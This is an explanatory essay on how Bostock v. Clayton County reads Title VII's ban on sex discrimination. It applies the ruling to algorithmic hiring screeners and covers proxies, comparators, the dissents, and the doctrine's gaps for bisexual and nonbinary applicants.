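# Bostock v. Clayton County and the use of sexual orientation and gender identity in algorithmic hiring

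## What does Title VII forbid, and where do screening models come in?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender. Title VII bans employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It does not mention sexual orientation or gender identity, so the Court based its decision on the word "sex." In the three cases before the Court, human managers had fired the employees. But Title VII covers hiring as well as firing, and software now ranks or rejects many applicants before anyone interviews them.

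It is hard to say how many employers use software to screen applicants. In *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article on hiring software and gender, Andrews and Bucher report that at least 407 Fortune 500 companies screen applicants with résumé scanners, automated video interviews or video games. They added up the customers of six recruiting platforms that include such tools or can add them, so the figure is better evidence of how many large employers have access to the tools than of how many use them.

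### Two kinds of discrimination

Section 703(a)(1), the central provision of Title VII, makes it illegal for an employer to reject an applicant, fire a worker or discriminate in pay or working conditions "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." Lawyers call these traits protected attributes. The quotation comes from the amended text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute.

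Employers can violate Title VII in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, means intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. A company commits disparate treatment if it turns away women with young children but hires men with children of the same age. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that the law strictly prohibits penalizing women in this way even if the employer doesn't dislike them, has sound statistics showing that they leave the workforce more often than men, and wants only to reduce turnover. This matters for software because it works by finding statistical patterns like these.

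Disparate impact arises, even without intent, when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a police department that requires all recruits to run at a certain speed. If the requirement excludes many more women than men, the department has to show a strong connection between the speed and the work.

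Under section 703(k), the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Even if it does, it can still lose if the person suing identifies an alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. The statute rules out business necessity as a defense to disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination.

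Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on disparate impact, which help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. Rescinding them would leave section 703(k) in force, since only Congress can repeal it.

### What "because of" requires

Most decisions have several causes, so courts need a test for when an employer has acted "because of" a protected attribute. Courts traditionally look for a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would have been different. To find one, the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Bostock*, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. If a crash happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each mistake is a but-for cause.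 So an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed to its decision.

Since 1991, employees have also been able to use an easier test, whose history the U.S. Supreme Court described in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), a retaliation case. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six Justices had agreed that an employee could win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating" or "substantial" factor in the decision. The employer could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress kept the motivating-factor test but weakened the employer's defense. Under section 703(m), an employee establishes a violation by showing that the attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway,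 a court may still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award some legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire anyone.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more on a test, and its software deducts three points from every woman's score. A woman whose answers earn 72 ends up with 69 and gets no interview. A man with the same answers would have got one, so her sex is a but-for cause of the rejection. Another woman's answers earn 60, and the deduction lowers her score to 57. She would have been rejected as a man too, so her sex is not a but-for cause. She can still argue that sex was a motivating factor and ask a court to end the deduction, but she cannot collect damages if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway.

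*Bostock* rests on the stricter but-for test. The Court noted that the 1991 test was "more forgiving" and that its analysis did not depend on that test.

### How a screening model works

A screening model is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants using data about them. It involves two programs, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "trainer" and the "screener." The trainer uses past data to produce the screener, which takes in one applicant's details and returns a score.

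The best public account of how companies build these models is *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), for which Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019. Individual products will have changed since then, but the sequence of choices the paper describes is general.

A retailer that wants a model to help it hire salespeople starts with past data, usually records of people it already employs. Eight of the 18 vendors built their models from data on a client's past and current employees. The model can use measurable facts about each person, called features, such as words in a résumé, answers to a questionnaire, behavior in a recorded interview or moves in a computer game. One vendor advertised "millions of data points" for each candidate. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales figures, performance reviews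 or how long people stay.

The trainer then searches for the combination of features that best predicts the chosen outcome among the retailer's existing staff. The screener uses that combination to score new applicants, and the retailer sets a cutoff and rejects those who score below it. Some products rank applicants instead, and a recruiter may stop reading partway down the list.

People make most of the choices in this sequence, and each can put a group at a disadvantage. Performance reviews may reflect the prejudices of the managers who wrote them. The past data also cover only people the retailer hired, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Raghavan and colleagues add that predicting success from current employees inherently favors applicants who resemble those employees.

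### Where a protected attribute can enter

Sex can enter a screening model most obviously as an input. If the retailer's records include each person's sex, the trainer can use it like any other feature. If women in the past data had lower sales, perhaps because managers gave them worse shifts, the screener may lower the score of every woman who applies. This has the same effect as the three-point deduction, except that nobody decided to deduct three points.

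Deleting the column does not solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. For example, Amazon's engineers tried to build a model that would pick the best candidates from résumés alone, and they trained it on résumés the company had received, mostly from men. Andrews and Bucher recount that the model rejected graduates of women's colleges and applicants whose résumés contained the word "women," such as those who had captained a women's soccer team. Amazon abandoned the project after about 500 attempts. The word "women" is easy to recognize as a proxy, but Raghavan and colleagues warn that with video it can be difficult or even impossible to tell whether a model has learned to use one, since faces carry information about ethnicity, gender, age and health.

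A builder can also use a protected attribute only in training. Two of the vendors in the 2019 review, HireVue and pymetrics, described doing this. They built a model, tested whether one group passed it much less often than another, and, if so, removed or gave less weight to the features most closely correlated with the attribute. Then they tested again. The finished screener receives no information about an applicant's sex or race, although the builder needed that information about other people to build it. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that individual decisions made this way do not amount to disparate treatment. This is a scholarly interpretation of the law, and they knew of no court challenge to the technique when they wrote.

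The remaining possibility is to leave the model alone and adjust its scores afterward. An employer could report each score as a percentile within the applicant's own group and take the top tenth of each group, or it could set separate cutoffs. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, use separate cutoffs to define discrimination in its simplest form. If the threshold for men differs from the threshold for women, some test score gets a person of one sex hired and a person of the other sex rejected. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to make either kind of adjustment to employment tests on the basis of a protected attribute.

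### The dilemma

An employer can try to avoid disparate treatment by keeping protected attributes out of its screening model, but the model may still exclude a group. If it passes half of the men who apply and a tenth of the women, the employer will have to justify the gap, even if applicants' sex was not an input.

Withholding a protected trait from a model can even make its predictions less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from college admissions in which teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race than those students deserve. A model without information about race can't adjust for this. A model with that information can detect that these students earn better college grades than their letters would predict, and raise its predictions to match. An employer could face the same problem if former managers undersell women in their references. But a model that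 scores a woman higher than a man with an equally strong reference treats applicants differently by sex, even though it does so to correct an error. Kleinberg and colleagues say the legal result in such a case is not entirely clear.

According to Patty and Penn, reducing disparate treatment can worsen disparate impact, and vice versa, and it is generally impossible to eliminate both. By disparate impact they mean a gap in outcomes, which is broader than the legal wrong, since Title VII allows a gap that the job justifies. An employer with a well-validated test may therefore be able to use it lawfully, but one with a weaker test is in a harder position. New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black firefighters stood to gain promotion and the city feared a disparate impact claim. Firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, then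 sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with them, concluding that the city would not have been liable for disparate impact if it had kept the results.

Under *Bostock*, a decision based on sexual orientation or transgender status is a decision based on sex, so this dilemma extends to both. An employer that suspects its model screens out gay applicants would need to know who is gay in order to check, but Raghavan and colleagues note that employers typically do not record this. If the employer obtained this information and used it to change individual scores, the applicants who lost out could claim sex discrimination.

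## What did the Supreme Court hold in Bostock, and how did it get there?

*Bostock* combined three lawsuits by employees who said their employers had fired them for being gay or transgender.

Gerald Bostock worked for Clayton County, Georgia, as a child welfare advocate. After ten years there, he joined a gay recreational softball league. According to the Supreme Court, influential members of the community allegedly made disparaging comments about this, and the county soon fired him for conduct "unbecoming" a county employee.

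Donald Zarda was a skydiving instructor on Long Island. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, gives the fullest account of his case in *Zarda v. Altitude Express, Inc.* (2018). Instructors jumped strapped to their clients, and Zarda sometimes told women he was gay so they would feel more comfortable. In June 2010 one client alleged that he had touched her inappropriately and had mentioned his sexual orientation to excuse it. Her boyfriend told Zarda's boss, who fired Zarda. Zarda denied touching her inappropriately and insisted he was fired only because he had said he was gay.

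Aimee Stephens worked at a funeral home in Michigan for almost six years while presenting as a man. In July 2013 she gave the owner, Thomas Rost, a letter saying that she would return from her vacation as a woman. Rost fired her just before she left. According to the Sixth Circuit in *EEOC v. R.G. & G.R. Harris Funeral Homes* (2018), he testified that he did so because Stephens "was no longer going to represent himself as a man."

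### The appeals courts disagree

The regional federal appeals courts, or circuits, make rulings that bind the trial courts in their areas. For decades they agreed that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation, and the EEOC held the same position until 2015. The Seventh Circuit reversed course in April 2017, and in February 2018 the Second Circuit overruled its earlier decisions and let Zarda's claim proceed. The next month the Sixth Circuit ruled for Stephens, reasoning that discrimination against transgender people is necessarily discrimination based on sex.

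A three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of Bostock's suit in a three-page opinion, *Bostock v. Clayton County Board of Commissioners* (2018). The judges explained that they had to follow a 1979 precedent, which the circuit had reaffirmed in 2017, "regardless of whether we think it was wrong." Federal law therefore allowed employers to fire someone for being gay in Georgia but not in New York.

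The Supreme Court resolved the conflict on June 15, 2020, ruling 6–3 for the employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined. Justices Alito, Thomas and Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect amended the statute. Zarda and Stephens had died by then, and their estates carried on the cases.

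The Court did not decide why any of the employees had been fired, because the employers accepted for the purposes of the appeal that they had fired them for being gay or transgender, and argued only that Title VII allowed it. When Bostock's case went back to Georgia, the real reason was still in dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bostock v. Clayton County*, he added a claim under the easier motivating-factor test, and in 2022 a magistrate judge found that a jury would have to decide whether his sexual orientation had contributed to the firing. The two sides then settled through mediation. In Zarda's case, a jury had already considered a similar question and rejected his claim under New York law. His federal claim survived only because that jury had applied a stricter test of causation than Title VII requires.

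### What the words meant in 1964

Gorsuch interpreted Title VII according to the ordinary public meaning of its words when Congress passed it. He went through the key words of section 703(a)(1) one at a time.

Justice Gorsuch started with the meaning of "sex." The employers argued that in 1964 it meant being biologically male or female. The employees argued that even then it covered some norms about gender identity and sexual orientation. The Court assumed the employers' definition for the sake of argument, because it did not think the choice would change the result. So *Bostock* does not redefine "sex" to include sexual orientation or gender identity, and the majority agreed that both are distinct concepts from sex.

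"Because of" calls for the but-for test, under which sex can be one cause among several. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress could have written a narrower law by using "solely" or "primarily because of," as it had in other statutes.

The employers also argued that firing someone violates the statute only if it amounts to discrimination. Gorsuch accepted this for the sake of argument and cited a 1954 dictionary that defined "discriminate" as making "a difference in treatment or favor." He concluded that discriminating against someone means treating that person worse than others in a similar situation. In a disparate treatment case, the employer must also intend the worse treatment.

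The remaining word was "individual," and much of the case depended on it. An employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike may treat men as a group no worse than women as a group. If Title VII required courts to compare groups, that employer would have a defense. But section 703(a)(1) uses "individual" three times, and Gorsuch noted that Congress could have made it illegal "to prefer one sex to the other." A court therefore has to ask how the employer would have treated this particular person if he or she had been the other sex. For example, a boss who fires a woman for refusing his sexual advances can't defend himself by showing that he usually favors women.

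From these readings, the Court concluded that an employer breaks the law if it intentionally bases a decision to fire someone even partly on that person's sex. An employer has done so if it would have made another choice if the employee's sex had been different.

### Changing one person's sex

Gorsuch applied the test to an employer with two employees who are both attracted to men. The employer sees no material difference between them except that one is a man and the other is a woman. If the employer fires the man because he is attracted to men, it punishes him for a trait it accepts in his female colleague. If he had been a woman attracted to men, he would have kept his job, so his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

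The woman in this example is the man's comparator, the real or imagined person a court compares him with, who differs from him in the protected attribute. The employers said the Court should instead compare Bostock with a lesbian, whom the county would also have fired. The dissenters made related objections.

For a transgender woman such as Stephens, the comparator is a woman identified as female at birth. If the employer would keep that woman but fires the transgender woman for living as a woman, it penalizes her for being identified as male at birth. According to the Sixth Circuit, the funeral home required women who dealt with the public to wear skirts and business jackets, and Rost fired Stephens because she intended to dress as a woman. The funeral home had not employed a female funeral director since about 1950, so the comparator in her case has to be hypothetical.

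The Court used a hypothetical to show that an employer can be liable for sex discrimination even if it treats men and women about equally as groups. An employer fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. It has fired each of them partly because of sex, so the Court concluded that it "doubles" its liability. The same is true if it fires both of them for being gay, because it would have kept a man attracted to women in Hannah's job and a woman attracted to men in Bob's.

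Gorsuch reasoned that sex is a but-for cause even when the employer would fire gay people of either sex. He compared this to opening a window because your house is too warm and it is cool outside. The cool air is a but-for cause, because you would have left the window shut on a hot day. That remains true even though you would also have opened it if the house had been cold and the day warm. In the same way, being male and being attracted to men can together get someone fired, and so can being female and being attracted to women.

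The employees had also argued that employers who object to gay and transgender workers are enforcing stereotypes about how men and women should behave. The Sixth Circuit had relied partly on this argument in Stephens's case, but as Leigh Thomas, then a Harvard law student, noted on the day of the decision, the Supreme Court did not. That could matter for screening models, because a person who relies on *Bostock* must show that the employer intentionally treated someone differently by sex, but not that anyone held, or any software reflected, a view about how men and women should behave.

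### Labels, motives and tardiness

The Court considered it irrelevant that an employer might have nothing against men or women and only want to avoid employing gay people, because the employer has to take sex into account to do that. Gorsuch imagined a company that fires anyone it knows to be gay. At the office holiday party, a model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Whether the employee gets fired depends entirely on whether the employee is a man or a woman. Gorsuch compared such an employer to someone who burns down a neighbor's house to improve the view, but still burns it down intentionally.

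It also doesn't matter what reason people would normally give for the firings. If a friend had asked the employees why they lost their jobs, they would probably have said it was for being gay or transgender. Gorsuch accepted this but pointed out that people in conversation mention the most informative cause and don't list every but-for cause. Title VII requires only that sex be one of those causes.

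The rule still lets employers fire people for many other reasons. If an employer fires a woman for tardiness and would have fired a man who was late just as often, changing her sex makes no difference, so she has no sex discrimination claim under this test. The same goes for incompetence, or even for supporting the wrong sports team. But if the employer fires women who are Yankees fans and keeps men who are, sex is again a but-for cause.

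Gorsuch treated being gay as more like the second Yankees example than like tardiness because he considered homosexuality and transgender status "inextricably bound up with sex." He meant that an employer cannot discriminate on these grounds without intentionally treating individuals differently because of their sex, not that the traits are loosely related to sex or that a policy against gay or transgender people would hurt one sex more than the other. This reasoning does not cover a neutral rule about tardiness that excludes more gay applicants than straight ones, so anyone challenging such a rule would need a different argument, such as disparate impact.

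### Two precedents

The Court found support in several of its earlier cases, including *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). In 1966, Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men with children that young. The trial court saw no bias against women as such, because between 75 and 80 percent of the people hired for the job she wanted were women. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women and another for men when both have young children.

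*Phillips* strongly supports two parts of the argument in *Bostock*. First, the company's decision depended on motherhood as well as sex, just as Clayton County's alleged decision depended on the sex to which Bostock was attracted as well as his own. Second, the company could not defend its treatment of one woman by pointing to the many women it had hired.

But the Court did not finally decide whether Martin Marietta had broken the law. Section 703(e) of Title VII allows an employer to hire by sex if sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification," meaning one that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires. The Justices thought this exception could arguably apply if family obligations interfered demonstrably more with women's work than with men's, and they sent the case back for evidence. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with sending it back but objected that this suggestion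 relied on old stereotypes about women. Gorsuch's statement in *Bostock* that the 1971 Court held such treatment "violated Title VII" is therefore a little too strong, though the Court did establish the point he needed, that the policy treated people differently because of sex.

The other case involved Joseph Oncale, who worked on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico with an all-male crew. He alleged that three of the men had sexually humiliated him, two had sexually assaulted him, and one had threatened to rape him. The lower courts dismissed his claim because the harassers were also men. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously revived it. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded that male-on-male harassment was "assuredly not the principal evil" that concerned Congress in 1964, but he wrote that a law's provisions govern even when they go beyond the main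 concerns of the legislators who passed it.

Gorsuch used *Oncale* to answer the objection that hardly anyone in 1964 expected Title VII to protect gay or transgender workers. He argued that many uses of the statute that now seem obvious were once unexpected. In 1965 the EEOC saw nothing discriminatory in listing men's and women's jobs separately, and in the 1970s some courts held that an employer could fire a woman for refusing his sexual advances. If judges enforced only the applications people had expected, they would have to bring those rules back. Gorsuch also declined to draw any conclusion from Congress's failure to pass bills adding sexual orientation to Title VII. Some members may have thought the law already covered it, and others may not have considered the question.

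*Oncale* gives less support to the claim that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination. Scalia insisted that a plaintiff must always prove that the harassment happened because of sex, for example by showing that the harasser treated men and women differently. The Eleventh Circuit had concluded in its 2017 ruling that *Oncale* did not support a claim about sexual orientation. *Oncale* shows that a claim can succeed even if Congress did not foresee it, but the link between sexual orientation and sex has to come from the but-for test.

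### The holding and the questions left open

*Bostock* contains a narrow holding and a broader statement. The Court described "today's holding" as a ban on firing employees on the basis of homosexuality or transgender status. Earlier in the opinion, Gorsuch wrote that these traits are "not relevant to employment decisions," adapting a phrase that four Justices had used about sex in *Price Waterhouse*. Lower courts have to follow the holding, but a broader remark that wasn't necessary to decide the case does not bind them in the same way.

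The reasoning in *Bostock* extends easily from firing to hiring, since section 703(a)(1) covers both in the same sentence and "because of" applies to both. *Phillips* was a hiring case, and the majority discussed an employer whose application form asks whether applicants are gay or transgender.

A court that took the phrase "not relevant to employment decisions" literally could apply it much more broadly. An employer might ask applicants about their sexual orientation only to check whether its screening model is biased, and never use the answers to decide whom to hire. The holding does not settle whether this is lawful. The opinion defines discriminating against people as treating them differently in a way that injures them, and it is not obvious that the check injures anyone.

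The employers had warned that sex-specific bathrooms, locker rooms and dress codes would not survive a ruling against them. The Court declined to rule on bathrooms, locker rooms "or anything else of the kind" and left other workplace policies to future cases. It also declined to decide what its reasoning meant for other federal and state laws against sex discrimination. Two days later, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Title VII Bars Discrimination Against Gay and Transgender Employees* (2020) predicted that courts would have to decide whether the reasoning extends to Title IX, which has similar wording and covers education programs that receive federal money. The same report said it was hard to predict how Title VII's exception for occupational qualifications would apply to transgender employees. For instance, the Supreme Court has allowed a maximum-security men's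 prison to require male guards, but *Bostock* does not address who would qualify as male for such a job.

The Court also left religious objections undecided, though they had been central to Stephens's case. Rost believed he would violate God's commands if he let her dress as a woman at work. The trial court ruled for the funeral home under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening someone's religious exercise unless doing so is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Sixth Circuit reversed, and the funeral home did not ask the Supreme Court to review the religious claim. Gorsuch noted that Title VII has its own exception for religious organizations and that the First Amendment can protect a religious institution's choice of ministers. He added that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act "might supersede Title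 VII's commands in appropriate cases," but did not say which cases.

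## Is the Court's test for "because of sex" sound?

The test in *Bostock* is whether the employer would have made a different choice if the employee's sex had been different. The main objection is that changing a gay man's sex also changes either his sexual orientation or the sex he is attracted to. An employer that objects only to gay people would keep a woman who is attracted to men but fire one who is attracted to women, so the result depends on which of them a court picks as the comparator.

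### Two possible comparators

Let S be a person's sex, M or W, and let A be the set of sexes that attract that person. Orientation follows from these two facts. A person is gay if A contains only S, straight if A contains only the other sex, and bisexual if A = {M, W}. An employer that refuses to employ gay men and lesbians follows the rule "fire if A = {S}." For Bostock and his two possible comparators, the rule gives these results:

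| | Sex (S) | Attracted to (A) | Orientation | Employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Bostock | M | {M} | gay | fires him |
| The majority's comparator | W | {M} | straight | keeps her |
| The employers' comparator | W | {W} | gay | fires her |

Changing S while A stays fixed changes the outcome. Changing S while orientation stays fixed does not.

Justice Gorsuch said the test changes "one thing at a time," but each comparator differs from Bostock in two of the three personal facts. The law professors Berman and Krishnamurthi press this point in *Bostock Was Bogus* (2021). They think the case probably came out right but that the majority's argument for the result fails. The definitions can't settle the matter either, because for anyone who is gay or straight, any two of the three facts determine the third.

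### The case for holding orientation fixed

The employers argued that a test meant to isolate the effect of sex has to hold sexual orientation constant. They said Clayton County would have fired a lesbian as quickly as a gay man, so Bostock's sex made no difference.

Justice Alito, in a dissent joined by Justice Thomas, accused the majority of rigging its comparison of a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and who, to the employer, differ only in sex. An employer who objects to gay people, he argued, would see a second difference, because the man is gay and the woman is not. In his view, Title VII lets employers consider any difference it does not list, even for foolish reasons, so an employer who thinks Scorpios make bad workers may refuse to hire them.

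Alito then added two more employees to the majority's example, a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. The employer fires the gay man and the lesbian and keeps the other two. The two it fires are of different sexes and are attracted to different sexes. They share only an attraction to their own sex, and Alito inferred that this was the employer's real motive. On his similar reading of the majority's office party example, the employer already knew that its model employee was a woman and thought well of her, and it fired her because it learned, when she introduced her wife, that she was a lesbian.

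Alito also pointed out that an employer could reject every gay applicant without knowing their sex. At oral argument, the employees' lawyer had conceded that someone who refused to reveal their sex would lose such a case. The majority did not accept the concession and held that a rule against gay applicants depends on sex even if the employer never learns anyone's sex.

Alito conceded that this might look like a "battle of labels," in which one side calls the employer's objection "attraction to men" and the other calls it "homosexuality." But he argued that the majority's position would fail even if both labels fit equally well, because the text would then be ambiguous. The U.S. Supreme Court had set aside legislative history, and what people in 1964 expected the law to cover, because it found the text unambiguous.

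### The majority's replies

Gorsuch first answered that the employers were in effect asking the Court to compare groups, or to require that sex be the only cause. He relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics appeared accurate, and the employer wanted to treat men and women equally as groups. It still lost because each woman paid more than she would have paid as a man.

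Berman and Krishnamurthi think this answer assumes what it needs to prove. An employer who fires both gay men and lesbians "doubles" its liability only if each firing is illegal, which was the question in the case. They also reject Gorsuch's comparison with the employer in *Phillips* that turned away mothers of young children, because only women can be mothers but both men and women can be gay.

Gorsuch's second answer is harder to dismiss. He imagined an employer who wants to revive 1950s gender roles and hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. The employer rejects a qualified woman who applies to be a mechanic but would have hired a man, which looks like plain sex discrimination. But the employer could say that this comparison changes both the applicant's sex and her defiance of gender roles. If we hold the defiance fixed, the right comparator is a man who applies to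 be a secretary, and the employer would reject him too.

This example has the same structure as Bostock's case, with the job in place of A and defying gender roles in place of being gay. Both men and women can defy gender roles, so the objection to *Phillips* does not apply. Anyone who wants to hold orientation fixed has to explain why the 1950s employer can't hold defiance of gender roles fixed in the same way.

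Interracial relationships raise the same difficulty. Several lower courts have held that an employer violates Title VII if it fires someone for having a spouse or partner of another race. If we change only the employee's race, the couple is no longer interracial and the employee keeps the job. If we also change the partner's race so that the couple stays interracial, the employer still fires the employee. Alito accepted that these firings are race discrimination, but he relied on history to explain why. He wrote that bans on "race-mixing" helped keep Black people in an inferior position, whereas discrimination against gay people has no such tie to subjugating men or women. Berman and Krishnamurthi answer that the statute does not mention history. If Alito uses history to read "because of race" broadly, he is not relying on the text alone.

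### Literal and ordinary meaning

Justice Kavanaugh's separate dissent makes an argument that does not depend on the comparator. He assumed for the sake of argument that firing someone for being gay might "as a very literal matter" involve a distinction based on sex. But he wrote that courts should follow ordinary meaning, and that the ordinary meaning of a phrase can be narrower than the literal meaning of its words. He noted that a ban on "vehicles in the park" literally covers a baby stroller, but no good judge would apply it to one. Similarly, "cold war" could literally mean any war fought in winter, but that is not its ordinary meaning.

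Kavanaugh thought "discriminate because of sex" was a phrase of this kind. He gave the example of an employer who has to fire two of four employees: a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. An employer who dislikes women would fire the two women, while one who dislikes gay people would fire the gay man and the lesbian. He argued that ordinary speakers see these as two different prejudices, and that Congress does too. Every federal statute that prohibits sexual orientation discrimination lists it in addition to sex discrimination.

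Gorsuch replied that neither the employers nor the dissenters had offered a different meaning for any of the words. A court can say which things people in 1919 called a "vehicle." Kavanaugh's evidence shows that people usually classify the two kinds of discrimination separately, but not that the categories can't overlap. The Court has treated sexual harassment, which also has its own name, as a kind of sex discrimination.

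Berman and Krishnamurthi discuss two surveys that asked people whether discriminating against a man because he is gay is discrimination "because of his sex." In James Macleod's survey, 60 percent of respondents said it clearly or probably is. In Kevin Tobia and John Mikhail's, 53 percent agreed, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Berman and Krishnamurthi, who side with Kavanaugh on ordinary meaning, distrust these answers. In the second survey, about one in six people denied that someone fired for a trait had lost the job "because of" that trait, and 36 percent said an employer who fired a man for being gay would also have fired a woman married to a man.

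Careless answers like these are a good reason not to let a survey decide a case. But the results also suggest that ordinary speakers today have no settled view, which makes it hard to accept Kavanaugh's claim that the answer is "plainly no."

### Is there a right comparator?

Berman and Krishnamurthi propose that when changing one fact forces us to change another, we shouldn't change a fact we know was among the decision-maker's reasons if we could instead change one that probably wasn't. They call this rule the Principle of Conservation in Motivational Analysis.

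They support it with an invented employee, Costock, whose boss fires him for supporting the University of Alabama's football team. None of the girls in Costock's fourth-grade class supported Alabama. His lawyer argues that a female Costock would have been in that class, so she would not have been an Alabama fan and would have kept her job. The lawyer concludes that the boss fired Costock because of his sex. This conclusion is absurd. Under the principle, the female Costock must still support Alabama, because the boss cared about football and knew nothing about the fourth grade. In the same way, if a county fires Bostock for being gay, the female Bostock must still be gay.

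The example is a good answer to scholars who would let employees choose any comparator that helps them. The principle less clearly decides *Bostock*, because applying it requires us to know how to describe the employer's reason. If the 1950s employer's reason is "she defies gender roles," the principle requires us to compare the would-be mechanic with a man who wants to be a secretary, and the employer wins. If his reason is "she is a woman applying for a man's job," he loses. We could also describe Clayton County's alleged reason as "he is a man attracted to men," so we still have to resolve Alito's battle of labels before we can apply the principle.

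*Not the Standard You're Looking For*, a later essay by Krishnamurthi (2022), reports a different answer from Katie Eyer, another law professor. Eyer considers orientation a superfluous category because it is defined entirely by a person's sex and the sex they are attracted to. Krishnamurthi responds that one could equally call attraction superfluous once sex and orientation are fixed. His logic holds for gay and straight people, but Eyer's answer fits the statute better, since Title VII names sex but not orientation, and the rule in the table uses only S and A.

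Berman and Krishnamurthi treat the case of transgender employees differently. They think the word "sex" in 1964 covered what we now call gender as well as biology, so firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination on an ordinary reading. Their version of the but-for test would not find sex discrimination by an employer that refuses to employ any transgender person, because they would compare a fired transgender man with a transgender woman, whom the employer would fire too. But for someone like Aimee Stephens, whose employer reacted to her plan to live as a woman, they say the best comparator is probably the same person before the transition.

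### Bisexual and nonbinary applicants

The dispute over comparators disappears if the applicant is bisexual. Suppose an employer rejects all bisexual applicants, and a bisexual man applies. His A is {M, W}. We can change S from M to W without changing A or his orientation. The employer would still reject the applicant, so sex is not a but-for cause of the rejection.

Gorsuch's example of the open window does not help with the bisexual applicant, who would still be rejected if only the applicant's sex were changed. In the example, changing the weather alone would leave the window shut, and you would open it only if the temperature in the house changed too.

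The majority opinion does not mention bisexual people. Berman and Krishnamurthi note that everyone seems to read *Bostock* as a ban on sexual orientation discrimination in general, but they argue that its test protects gay and straight employees and not bisexual ones, which they consider a serious flaw. An employer with a rule against hiring gay or bisexual applicants would have to drop the part about gay applicants but could keep the part about bisexual ones, which would be a strange result.

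Some bisexual employees can still win under the majority's test. Suppose a manager meets a bisexual man's husband and fires the man for being married to another man. If the employee were a woman with the same husband, the manager would have no objection. The gap concerns employers who know that someone is bisexual and would reject a bisexual person of either sex.

The test also fails to cover a rule against nonbinary applicants, who do not identify as simply a man or a woman. For a transgender woman, the majority changed the sex identified at birth and held her present identity fixed. The comparator was therefore a woman identified as female at birth, whom the employer would have kept. Making the same change for a nonbinary applicant gives another nonbinary applicant, and the employer rejects both. Krishnamurthi makes a related point about an employer that refuses to employ anyone whose sex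 it can't determine from their appearance. A comparator of another sex who looks the same would lose the job too.

Scholars have suggested several ways to close these gaps:

- A court could reason by analogy and hold that if Title VII protects gay employees, it must protect bisexual ones. Krishnamurthi finds this sensible but points out that it adds something to the but-for test.
- It could read "sex" more broadly. If the word includes gender identity, then being nonbinary is itself a fact about the applicant's sex, and changing that fact changes the outcome. The majority assumed the narrower, biological meaning, so this would go beyond its reasoning.
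- It could ask whether the employer's rule depends on the concept of sex. Krishnamurthi and Peter Salib call this "conceptual causation," and Krishnamurthi sees traces of it in Gorsuch's remark that nobody can explain the word "homosexual" without mentioning sex.

The last approach covers bisexual applicants easily, since nobody can define bisexuality without mentioning men and women. But Title VII forbids discrimination because of "such individual's" sex. You can say that someone is attracted to both men and women without knowing that person's own sex, which you would need to know to say whether they are gay. A court that protected bisexual applicants on this ground would have to explain why a rule that mentions sex in general depends on the sex of the person it excludes.

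### But-for causation as a general theory

Despite these gaps, Eyer wants courts to put the but-for test at the center of discrimination law. The main complaint in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (Eyer, 2021) is that courts have long confused literal disparate treatment with intentional discrimination. Literal disparate treatment occurs whenever someone of another race or sex would have fared better, while intentional discrimination requires the trait to play a conscious part in the decision. Eyer argues that because courts never settled which they were looking for, they built up technical rules that end most cases early. Motions to dismiss and summary judgments, which stop a case before trial, account for 86 percent of litigated outcomes.

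Eyer would instead have judges and juries ask one factual question, whether the outcome would have been different if the person's protected attribute had been different. They would not need to identify a prejudiced person or find that anyone was aware of a bias. This would matter a great deal for software, since a model may treat women worse without anyone having decided that it should. The Court has not gone this far, and in *Bostock* it still referred to an employer who "intentionally" treats someone worse.

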